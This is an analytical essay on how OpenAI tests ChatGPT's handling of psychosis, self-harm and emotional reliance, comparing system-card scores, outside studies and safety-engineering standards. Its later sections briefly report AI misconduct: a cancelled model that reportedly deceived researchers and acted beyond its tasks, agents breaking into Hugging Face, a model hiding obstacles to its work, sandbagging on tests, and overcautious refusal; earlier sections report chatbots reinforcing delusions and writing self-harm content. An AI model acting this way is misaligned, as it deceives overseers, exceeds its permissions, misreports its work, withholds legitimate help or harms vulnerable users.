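In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT on the ChatGPT website on 28 and 29 August 2025. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send and 79 similar messages without such symptoms, and sent them all to each version. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. In one pair, described by The Washington Times (2026), a woman suspected that a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her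 "spot the clues". It gave a much more sensible reply to a woman who suspected her husband of an affair.

The team reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages with the odds for ordinary ones. The ratio was 9 for GPT-5 Auto, 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version. Several news reports, including Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), described the first figure as "nine times the rate", but an odds ratio does not compare rates. If 10% of the ordinary messages got a poor reply, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 50% of the psychotic ones did, which is five times the rate. On the same assumption, the figure would be about 61% for GPT-4o and 83% for the free version.

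Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist and co-author, told The Washington Times that the team found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. But the study used only 79 psychotic messages per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Its plausible values range from about 4 to 21 for GPT-5 and from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o.

The two studies may also have tested different versions of GPT-5. Au Yeung and colleagues used a service for developers, where they most likely reached the slower reasoning model. People using GPT-5 Auto on the website often get the fast model, whose answers OpenAI later scored at 27%. The study by Shen and colleagues therefore better reflects what ChatGPT users saw that August, at least in the first message of a conversation.

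Their team also found that ChatGPT did worse with grandiose or disorganised messages than with delusional ones. Grandiosity is a sign of mania, as in OpenAI's own example of the sleepless driver who feels invincible.

### Suicide and self-harm: a contrary result

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found GPT-5 more dangerous than GPT-4o. According to Futurism, when the group sent requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 responses, including some to requests that GPT-4o had refused.

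OpenAI's training method may explain this. The company trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which are meant to be as helpful as is safe. The model may therefore give a partial or general answer where an older model would have refused. This can work well for a worried parent or a student, but it gives a determined user more material. Whether the answers count as harmful then depends on the grader's standard, and a campaign group's standard will probably be stricter than OpenAI's.

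In a similar comparison, part of the trial of the mental-health chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 18% of those about eating disorders and 31% of those about drug use, compared with 0.4%, 8.4% and 9.9% for Ash. The team had an interest in Ash's success, and a product with one purpose can refuse more freely. More worryingly, later versions of GPT-5 did worse on suicide and self-harm, with rates of 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. Improving how models talk to distressed people evidently does not guarantee an improvement in what they will write on request.

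In the same study, GPT-5 never directly answered the six suicide-related questions that clinicians rated very high risk, but it directly answered the five rated high risk about a third of the time. Direct answers can be appropriate, so this is better evidence that the model distinguishes levels of danger than that it is unsafe.

### Dependence: the MIT simulations

The closest outside equivalent to OpenAI's emotional-reliance test is in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, an MIT Media Lab paper by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025). They collected 18 reported cases of harm involving chatbots, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. In each, the simulated user's condition worsens through stages taken from clinical research.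 Four models replied to the same messages, and an automated grader decided whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

GPT-5 scored highest, with replies that improved matters 86.7% of the time on average. Google's Gemma 3 was next at 57.2%. GPT-5's rate was 95.4% for depression and 91.9% for suicide, and it was lowest for addiction, at 71.6%.

Some of the addiction scenarios describe what OpenAI would call emotional reliance. In one, a young girl calls the chatbot her secret best friend, then is late for ballet because she would rather be with it, and panics when it doesn't answer. GPT-5's 71.6% is far below the 97.6% that OpenAI reported for its October model. A neutral reply would pass OpenAI's test but does not count as an improvement in MIT's. That difference can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-5 rarely received a neutral grade. The researchers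 also tested the model without the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds, and they may not have used the October version.

GPT-5 also handled early distress less well. Its replies improved matters 76.4% of the time at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. OpenAI's test would tend to miss this weakness because it begins once reliance is visible.

A serious limitation of the study is that GPT-5 wrote the users' messages and a smaller version of GPT-5 graded the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5 over its rivals. The messages were also fixed in advance, so the replies could not calm the simulated user or make things worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not include GPT-4o in the comparison, so they could not measure how much GPT-5 had improved on it.

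### Teenagers, and conversations that go on

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). The scenarios drew on the psychiatrists' clinical experience and covered 13 conditions that affect teenagers, including anxiety, eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder, psychosis and mania. The testers used single messages and long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually and indirectly. They tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts with parental controls switched on. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025) lists the version as GPT-5 under the Model Spec of 27 October, which makes this one of the few outside tests to cover ChatGPT after the update.

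The chatbots answered explicit statements about suicide much better than before. In longer conversations they missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs", signs of illness scattered over several messages, and often attributed them to physical or lifestyle causes. The organisation rated the use of chatbots for teenagers' mental health "Unacceptable". The rating covers all four products and has no scores, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT compared with the others or how much it had improved.

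The Stanford team was more positive when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition instead of a general suggestion to call a hotline. But she said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's 95% figure is compatible with her criticism because it covered requests for self-harm instructions, and refusing a request is a different skill from recognising a pattern.

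Few researchers have tested conversations of realistic length. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk conversations that clinicians helped to calibrate, found that many models performed strongly, but its simulated conversations stop at 20 turns. A longer test, reported by 404 Media, ran to 116 turns with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers compared replies at the first message, after 50 turns and at the end. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, unlike the newer GPT-5.2.

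The outside testers also disagree with OpenAI about what makes a good reply. Common Sense Media criticises chatbots for ending replies with questions that invite more conversation, and wants them to refer distressed teenagers to a person quickly. Both sample replies in OpenAI's October announcement end with a question to the user.

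## What effect have the new tests had on later releases?

OpenAI first reported the two new tests as part of its standard set when it released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, 16 days after announcing the tests. The new fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored worse than the October model on both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released it anyway and promised to keep investigating.

### GPT-5.1 and the first drop

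| Subject | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.466 | 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 0.950 |

*not_unsafe scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card; higher is better. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer.*

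OpenAI called both drops slight, and they are small in percentage points, but the failure rate doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Each test had more than 1,000 conversations in October. If the November sets were about as large, chance can't explain the drops. GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August model on both subjects, and slightly better than the October model on self-harm.

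The slower models did surprisingly badly on mental health. GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania. In September 2025 OpenAI had started routing messages from acutely distressed users to the slower models as the safer choice. This made sense at the time, because GPT-5 Thinking beats the August fast model on every row of the table and OpenAI could hardly have known about these failures before it had a test for them.

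OpenAI also compared the new and old models in live A/B tests, though it warned that the estimates had wide error bars. GPT-5.1 Instant was estimated to do slightly better than the October model on mental health, worse on emotional reliance, and about the same on self-harm, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in all three results. It had high confidence in only one result, which was that GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved on emotional reliance, although that model's test score in that category had fallen.

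A low-confidence estimate could reflect no change, or a change in the other direction. On mental health, then, the model's test score clearly fell, and the live estimate was too uncertain to offset that. The case for holding the model back was stronger on emotional reliance, because the test and the live estimate both pointed to a worse model. OpenAI called this a "possible regression" and noted that the model still did better than the August version, but that version had failed almost a third of the emotional-reliance test.

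OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch, when more conversations would make the estimates more precise, and would then decide whether it needed further measures, such as routing some messages to a safer model. This alternative to delaying the release is defensible if the follow-up happens quickly, but it means the company learns whether the drop was real from conversations with actual users.

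### The pressure for a warmer chatbot

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" with a target for growth in daily users. GPT-5.1 came out the next month. Also in October, about two weeks before OpenAI published any scores on its new tests, Sam Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health issues.

OpenAI then gave users more control over ChatGPT's personality, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. It also planned to let adults have erotic conversations, which would lift the ban dating from its dispute over Replika. The company said it would ask its new advisory council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it had already announced the plan. In August 2026 it was still using a filter to block graphic erotic content.

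OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. A friendlier manner could plausibly lower the model's emotional reliance score, but it is a less obvious explanation for the drop on mental health. No published source connects the growth target with the lower scores, so it would be premature to conclude that the company made the model warmer to win back users and that emotional reliance rose as a result.

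### From fixed conversations to simulated users

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 performed better than earlier versions on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. But Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to direct requests about suicide and self-harm more often than GPT-5 had, so the improvement did not extend to every kind of conversation.

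In 2026 OpenAI changed the tests. The original ones use a fixed conversation, and the model under test writes only the next reply. In the newer "dynamic" tests, a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies. OpenAI instructs these users to be adversarial but realistic. According to ai-productivity.pages.dev's summary of the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on these tests than every earlier model in the series.

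Unlike the fixed tests, the dynamic ones can detect a model that gradually comes to agree with a user. The grader checks all of the model's replies, and the score is the share that break no rule.

The score is an average over replies, which makes it harder to interpret. If every conversation has 20 replies, a model that fails throughout one conversation in ten scores 0.90, and so does a model that gives two bad replies in every conversation, even though users would have very different experiences with them. Easy moments, such as the opening exchange, also raise the score. On the dynamic mental-health test, every model in the August 2026 comparison scored between 0.977 and 0.996, so that test has little room left to show progress.

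OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. The first two cards were published 16 days apart, yet the same August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November. On self-harm intent, OpenAI's October figures showed the October model with almost 50% fewer failures than the August one, but both scored 0.893 in the November card. Some of the improvement OpenAI first reported therefore depended on which conversations it used or how it graded them.

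Readers can safely compare models only within the same table. Even there, OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it first released.

### The August 2026 update

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, and users on the free and cheapest plans got a new default model, apparently the smaller Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, reports the safety test scores. OpenAI ran the tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way.

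| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.839 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 0.852 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.977 |

*Results of the simulated-user tests, from OpenAI: the share of the model's replies that break no rule.*

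The June update cut the failure rate on the self-harm test from about 15% to 3.3%, the best evidence in any system card that OpenAI was using the tests to improve a model already in service. Sol's failure rate was 9.9%, three times as high. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model the same day, saying that it had seen no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in live experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the test results and live experiments disagreed.

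There are decent arguments for that decision. The tests simulate adversarial users, who are rare in practice. OpenAI also runs the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in ChatGPT, so a reply that fails the test might never reach a real person.

But "no increase" from a live experiment may mean very little when failures are rare. Suppose OpenAI had tried Sol on 100,000 people for a week. At the rates it published in October 2025, they would have sent about 1,100 messages with signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If the old model answered one in 1,000 of those messages badly, OpenAI would expect about one bad reply. If the new model failed three times as often, it would expect about three, and a difference that small could not be distinguished from chance. The live result would be more convincing if the experiment were much larger or the failure rate higher, but OpenAI did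 not publish the size of the experiment or the failure rate.

In the same card, Sol's score on disallowed sexual content also fell significantly, from 0.970 to 0.914, about as much as its self-harm score. OpenAI pointed to an extra filter outside the model, intended to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users, while for self-harm it pointed to the live result and further monitoring.

The score on the older, fixed self-harm test barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. If OpenAI had kept only that kind of test, it would have missed the drop that the new method detected. OpenAI still went ahead with the release.

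OpenAI already uses a better method for finding rare failures before launch, in coding. Before releasing GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, it took about 50,000 real tasks from its own staff, simulated how the new model would have handled them, and counted seriously misaligned actions. GPT-6 Sol had 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. Although such actions occurred only about once per 1,000 tasks, OpenAI could still distinguish the two models because both worked on the same tasks. Testing a new model in the same way on old conversations with people in crisis would raise privacy questions but pose no new risk to those people.

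### GPT-6 and a broader set of tests

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated-user tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two smaller models released on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their GPT-5.6 equivalents, with no statistically significant differences. If OpenAI compared them with the August versions of GPT-5.6, the smaller models had not clearly recovered from ChatGPT's decline on self-harm that month.

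OpenAI also checked whether its models were overcautious, which the scores for forbidden replies don't measure. It plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and found that Astra improved on both. It conceded that some of Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Another set of conversations covers self-harm and violence where the risk isn't clear from any single message. This resembles the "breadcrumbs" problem that Common Sense Media found in 2025, when chatbots missed signs of illness scattered over several messages. OpenAI reported significant gains for Astra.

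On 23 September OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a test that anyone can run (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI wrote it with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, and it covers emergencies as well as ordinary conversations, such as coping with stress or supporting a relative. OpenAI argued that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad, predefined criteria. Two weeks later the benchmark appeared in the system card for an update to the smaller models (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), and it appeared again in the card for GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

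Outsiders can now check one of OpenAI's mental-health results, but they still can't check results from the original two tests. Because the new test's questions are public, they may end up in the training data of future models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. Scores would then rise even if the models hadn't improved.

### The tests for teenagers

The August card was also the first with separate scores for users under 18. OpenAI's rules for these users are stricter on emotional reliance, sexual content, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods, so a reply that is allowed for an adult may break the rules for a teenager.

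| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

*Scores from OpenAI; higher is better.*

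The weakest subject was eating disorders, where the June model had broken the rules in more than a third of the test conversations. Emotional reliance was the only subject on which both August models scored lower than the June model.

OpenAI wrote that none of the differences between these models was statistically significant. But a gap as wide as 0.635 to 0.808 would be insignificant only if the test had fewer than about 50 conversations. Either the test sets are that small, in which case the slight changes on emotional reliance and self-harm can't be distinguished from chance, or OpenAI did not mean the statement to cover every row.

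For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included the rules for teenagers in the model's main post-training, whereas earlier models had received additional safety data. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. GPT-6 Sol also improved on all six. GPT-6 Luna improved on five and did worse on self-harm, though not significantly.

### Safeguards around the model

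OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT safer without relying on the model's next reply. In August 2025 it was still researching how to carry a warning from one chat to the next. Nine months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explained OpenAI's solution, the safety summary.

A safety summary is a short factual note about something worrying in an earlier conversation. A model trained for the purpose writes it, ChatGPT uses it only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long it should influence replies. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take more account of earlier parts of the same conversation.

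OpenAI measured the effect using conversations it had designed to be difficult. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, what it calls safe-response performance improved by 50%. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39%. For conversations about harming other people, the improvements were 16% within a single conversation and 52% across several.

OpenAI did not give the earlier rates. But if the share of safe replies in long conversations rose by half, it was at most two thirds before, since it can't exceed 100% now. So on the company's hardest tests, at least a third of the replies to people at risk of suicide had been unsafe or inadequate until that spring.

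OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more to the user, because a note that misdescribes a joke or a short story could lead to weeks of guarded answers. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis, mania or emotional reliance. Yet summaries would seem most useful for delusions and attachment, which develop over many conversations. When OpenAI discussed extending the method, it gave biology and cybersecurity as examples. It may have good reason to be cautious, since many people would object to a company keeping notes on how attached they are to its product.

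Less is known about Trusted Contact, which lets users choose someone to be reached in a crisis. OpenAI was still promising the feature in February 2026. By 14 May it was listing "connecting people with someone they trust" among the things its systems do when a user is in distress. It published figures for the summaries that day but none for Trusted Contact.

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, five months after Matthew Raine had asked the Senate for this. GPT-4o was behind most of the complaints, and removing it probably helped some users more than any test did. But the withdrawal is poor evidence that the tests led to the decision, because in the same month OpenAI retired the October version of GPT-5, which had the best scores of any fast model in the GPT-5.1 card on both mental health and emotional reliance.

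### What outsiders found

The largest independent test appeared on 31 August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce checked the models' responses for 14 kinds of behaviour. It found that newer models respond much better to users who are obviously in crisis but still sometimes struggle with more ambiguous requests, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide.

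This broadly supports OpenAI's account of progress, and it comes from Transluce, which has no chatbot of its own to promote. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did cooperate, giving Transluce special access to study how the apps most people use differ from the developer versions that most researchers test. OpenAI's published rules on fiction also leave open the weakness that Transluce found. The test conversations ran to a little over 20 messages each, much shorter than the ones in the lawsuits.

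The outside verdict was harsher for teenagers. Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October 2026, after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had reported better under-18 scores for GPT-6 weeks earlier. Both results can be right, because OpenAI scored replies to a set of prompts, while Common Sense Media tested the whole product, including alerts to parents that arrived late or not at all.

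### Has any of these tests blocked a launch?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model's shortfall was not in emotional reliance or psychosis. If it had been, this would be the most important event in the history of these tests.

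OpenAI seems to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons other than how it handled distressed users. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These are faults in an agent that works on a computer. Nobody has reported that the model did badly with distressed users, although OpenAI has not published its full results.

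The case does show that OpenAI will cancel a major release over behaviour, which it had promised in May 2025 to treat as possible grounds for blocking a launch. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that an Astra model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. In the same card, however, OpenAI describes the simulated-user tests as a way to find problems that emerge over long exchanges and to keep improving.

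Even a worse result on alignment doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November although it acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool that reduced the problem. It had done much the same with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, going ahead after it judged a drop tolerable or found a way to compensate.

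There is no published case in which a test of mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm blocked or delayed a launch. Outsiders can't tell from the published record whether this has happened, because OpenAI writes system cards only for models it releases. If a candidate model did badly on psychosis and OpenAI retrained it before release, outsiders would see only the better version. The tests would still have affected the release, and the jump in self-harm scores between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant suggests that something like this happens between releases.

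OpenAI released one model that scored 0.883 on the fixed mental-health test and another that scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm test, both after clear drops. If OpenAI has a minimum score for public release, it is no higher than 0.883 on the first test and 0.901 on the second.

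## Does this amount to adopting a hazard in the safety-engineering sense?

OpenAI has only partly adopted emotional reliance as a hazard in this sense. It has defined emotional reliance, written a rule against encouraging it, and built tests and live measurements to check its models. It has not published a rating of how serious the harm is, a limit on acceptable risk, or the name of anyone who must sign off on the remaining risk. Safety engineers use those later steps to decide whether a product ships.

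### What the standards ask for

ISO 14971, an international standard last revised in 2019, covers risk management for medical devices. MIL-STD-882E, issued by the US Department of Defense in 2012, does the same for military systems. Here, "adopting a hazard" means taking it through the whole process that both standards describe, though neither uses the phrase.

The maker begins by identifying the hazard and working out how it could hurt someone. Under ISO 14971 it must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. OpenAI called Adam Raine's conversations "misuse" in court, but under this standard the analysis would still have to include them if they were reasonably foreseeable.

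The maker then rates the harm for severity and likelihood. MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, and any death falls in the highest, "catastrophic". Its likelihood levels run from "frequent" to "improbable", and a matrix assigns each pair of ratings a high, serious, medium or low risk.

Next, the maker sets a requirement that should reduce the risk and verifies that the product meets it. Some risk nearly always remains, and somebody has to accept it. ISO 14971 lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to write down the criteria in advance. For military systems, a program manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious one needs a more senior executive and the agreement of someone who represents the system's users.

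The maker records all this in a hazard log, which ISO 14971 calls a risk management file and MIL-STD-882E a hazard tracking system. A good log lets an inspector trace any hazard from the analysis to the requirement, the test result and the signature. Once the product is in use, the maker collects reports of trouble and reopens the analysis if they reveal a new hazard or suggest that a known one is worse than estimated.

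### Emotional reliance, step by step

| Step | What OpenAI has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | A one-sentence definition | The full taxonomy |
| Rate severity and likelihood | An estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment | A severity rating, or the share of those users who come to harm |
| Set a requirement | The Model Spec's rule on real-world ties | – |
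| Verify | Scores on fixed and simulated conversations | The test conversations, or how often the grader agrees with clinicians |
| Accept the remaining risk | Comments on score changes in system cards | A pass mark, or who decides |
| Keep a log | System cards and dated versions of the Model Spec | A record linking each rule to its tests and to a decision |
| Use reports from the field | Estimated changes in live traffic | A count of incidents, or a rule for reopening the analysis |

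*The steps combine ISO 14971 and MIL-STD-882E.*

The case for calling this adoption is stronger than the gaps may suggest. Before October 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for emotional reliance. It now has a definition, a rule that developers can't override, a score that it reports with new ChatGPT models, and a way to estimate failures in live traffic. It has also changed its tests in response to problems in real use, adding simulated users and separate tests for teenagers. A device maker would recognise this as the last step in the table feeding back into the fourth.

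ISO 14971 distinguishes hazards from harms, and emotional reliance is closer to a harm because OpenAI defines it by what happens to the user. The hazards would be the model behaviours that can cause it, such as claiming a special bond or steering the user away from friends. A hazard log would normally list these behaviours separately and give each its own test. OpenAI publishes one score for all of them, so a model could improve on one behaviour and worsen on another without anyone outside the company noticing.

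Traceability is weak in other places too. The fixed test only partly covers the Model Spec's rule against escalating closeness, because the test conversations already show signs of reliance. OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers on 18 August 2026, 12 days after it first published test scores for users under 18. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI then changed the tests to match.

### Why the severity rating matters

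If OpenAI rated emotional reliance on the MIL-STD-882E matrix, the result would depend on the worst outcome it considered credible. If that was a user missing some days of work, the harm would be "marginal". At an "occasional" likelihood, the risk would be medium, and a program manager could accept it. If it was suicide, an outcome that several families allege, the harm would be "catastrophic". The same likelihood would make the risk high, and one of the most senior officials in the organisation would have to accept it.

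OpenAI's prevalence estimate doesn't establish the likelihood of harm, because nobody knows how many of the people it counts are harmed. But when a maker can't estimate that likelihood, ISO 14971 still requires it to list the possible consequences and take them into account. OpenAI could therefore publish a severity rating now, even though a good likelihood figure may take years.

The usual likelihood levels also fit ChatGPT badly. MIL-STD-882E suggests calling a harm "improbable" if its chance is below one in a million over the life of an item. A harm just under that threshold would be unlikely to occur in a fleet of a few hundred aircraft, but it could affect about 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

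### A score without a limit

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows how differently the company treats other dangers. For biological risk, it ran four tests of whether a model could help a novice, each with a threshold. Both new models exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI classed them as High capability and applied the required safeguards. Neither model exceeded the threshold on either of the two tests for the Critical level.

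For emotional reliance, the card compares the new models' scores with the old one's. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the simulated-user test was 3.9%, against 1.1% for the June model it replaced. OpenAI described the two as largely comparable, with self-harm as the only statistically significant drop. That may be a fair reading of a noisy test. But if each new model only has to be roughly as good as the last, several small declines could add up to a large one without any single release looking alarming.

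OpenAI has a reasonable objection to a fixed pass mark. It keeps changing its tests, so a limit of 0.95 would have meant something different each time. It could avoid this problem with a relative limit, since it already reruns older models for each system card and could require new models to match one of them. If it had chosen the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant as the reference, GPT-5.1 Instant would have fallen short on both mental health and emotional reliance the following month. OpenAI could still have released it, but a named executive would have had to accept the shortfall in writing.

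In May 2025 OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", weighing numbers and testers' impressions, so somebody presumably approves the results on emotional reliance. The company hasn't said who, or what would lead that person to withhold approval.

### Outside the Preparedness Framework

Emotional reliance also falls outside the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe dangers. On 1 September 2026, when OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's second version, from April 2025.

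OpenAI is revising the framework, but the new version apparently won't cover users' mental health. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version will combine the company's safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security.

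The same post illustrates how much more strongly OpenAI responds to hazards in the framework. After the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. When a ChatGPT model's self-harm score fell the same month, OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring.

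Emotional reliance arguably belongs in the framework, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and they don't have to come from a single event. If one in 500 of the 1.2 million users who show heightened attachment in a week came to grave harm, that would be 2,400 people. Nobody knows whether the true share is anywhere near one in 500.

Even so, emotional reliance would probably fail the framework's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, since many people recover from an unhealthy attachment and OpenAI can withdraw a model. It also wouldn't fit the framework's Research Categories, which are for possible severe harms that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well enough to track, such as a model deliberately underperforming on tests. There is also a precedent for handling such problems elsewhere, since OpenAI said when it removed persuasion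 from the framework that it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

So the exclusion is defensible, but the lack of equivalent rules outside the framework is harder to defend, especially as OpenAI has since shown that it can write them. On 28 May 2026 it published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under these rules, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. In safety engineering terms, this is risk acceptance, with a start on a rule for reopening the analysis.

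These rules cover risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributes to deaths one at a time would never reach that threshold. One of the four categories, "harmful manipulation", sounds close to emotional reliance, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The document also describes an incident response plan with a "broad scope", which might cover a user's suicide, though OpenAI doesn't say.

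### Could there be a private hazard log?

Medical device makers don't normally publish their risk management files, and ISO 14971 doesn't require them to. OpenAI may have a severity rating, a pass mark and a named owner in an internal document, so their absence from system cards is weak evidence that they don't exist.

But US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors can examine a device maker's files, and in Europe outside bodies review those files before certifying many devices. Until California's audits begin, no inspector has a comparable role for ChatGPT's mental-health risks. The plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain some documents in discovery, but that is a slow and adversarial way to check a safety process.

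In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce had just run the largest independent test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, so it would be well placed to review OpenAI's mental-health tests too, but OpenAI has not announced such a review.

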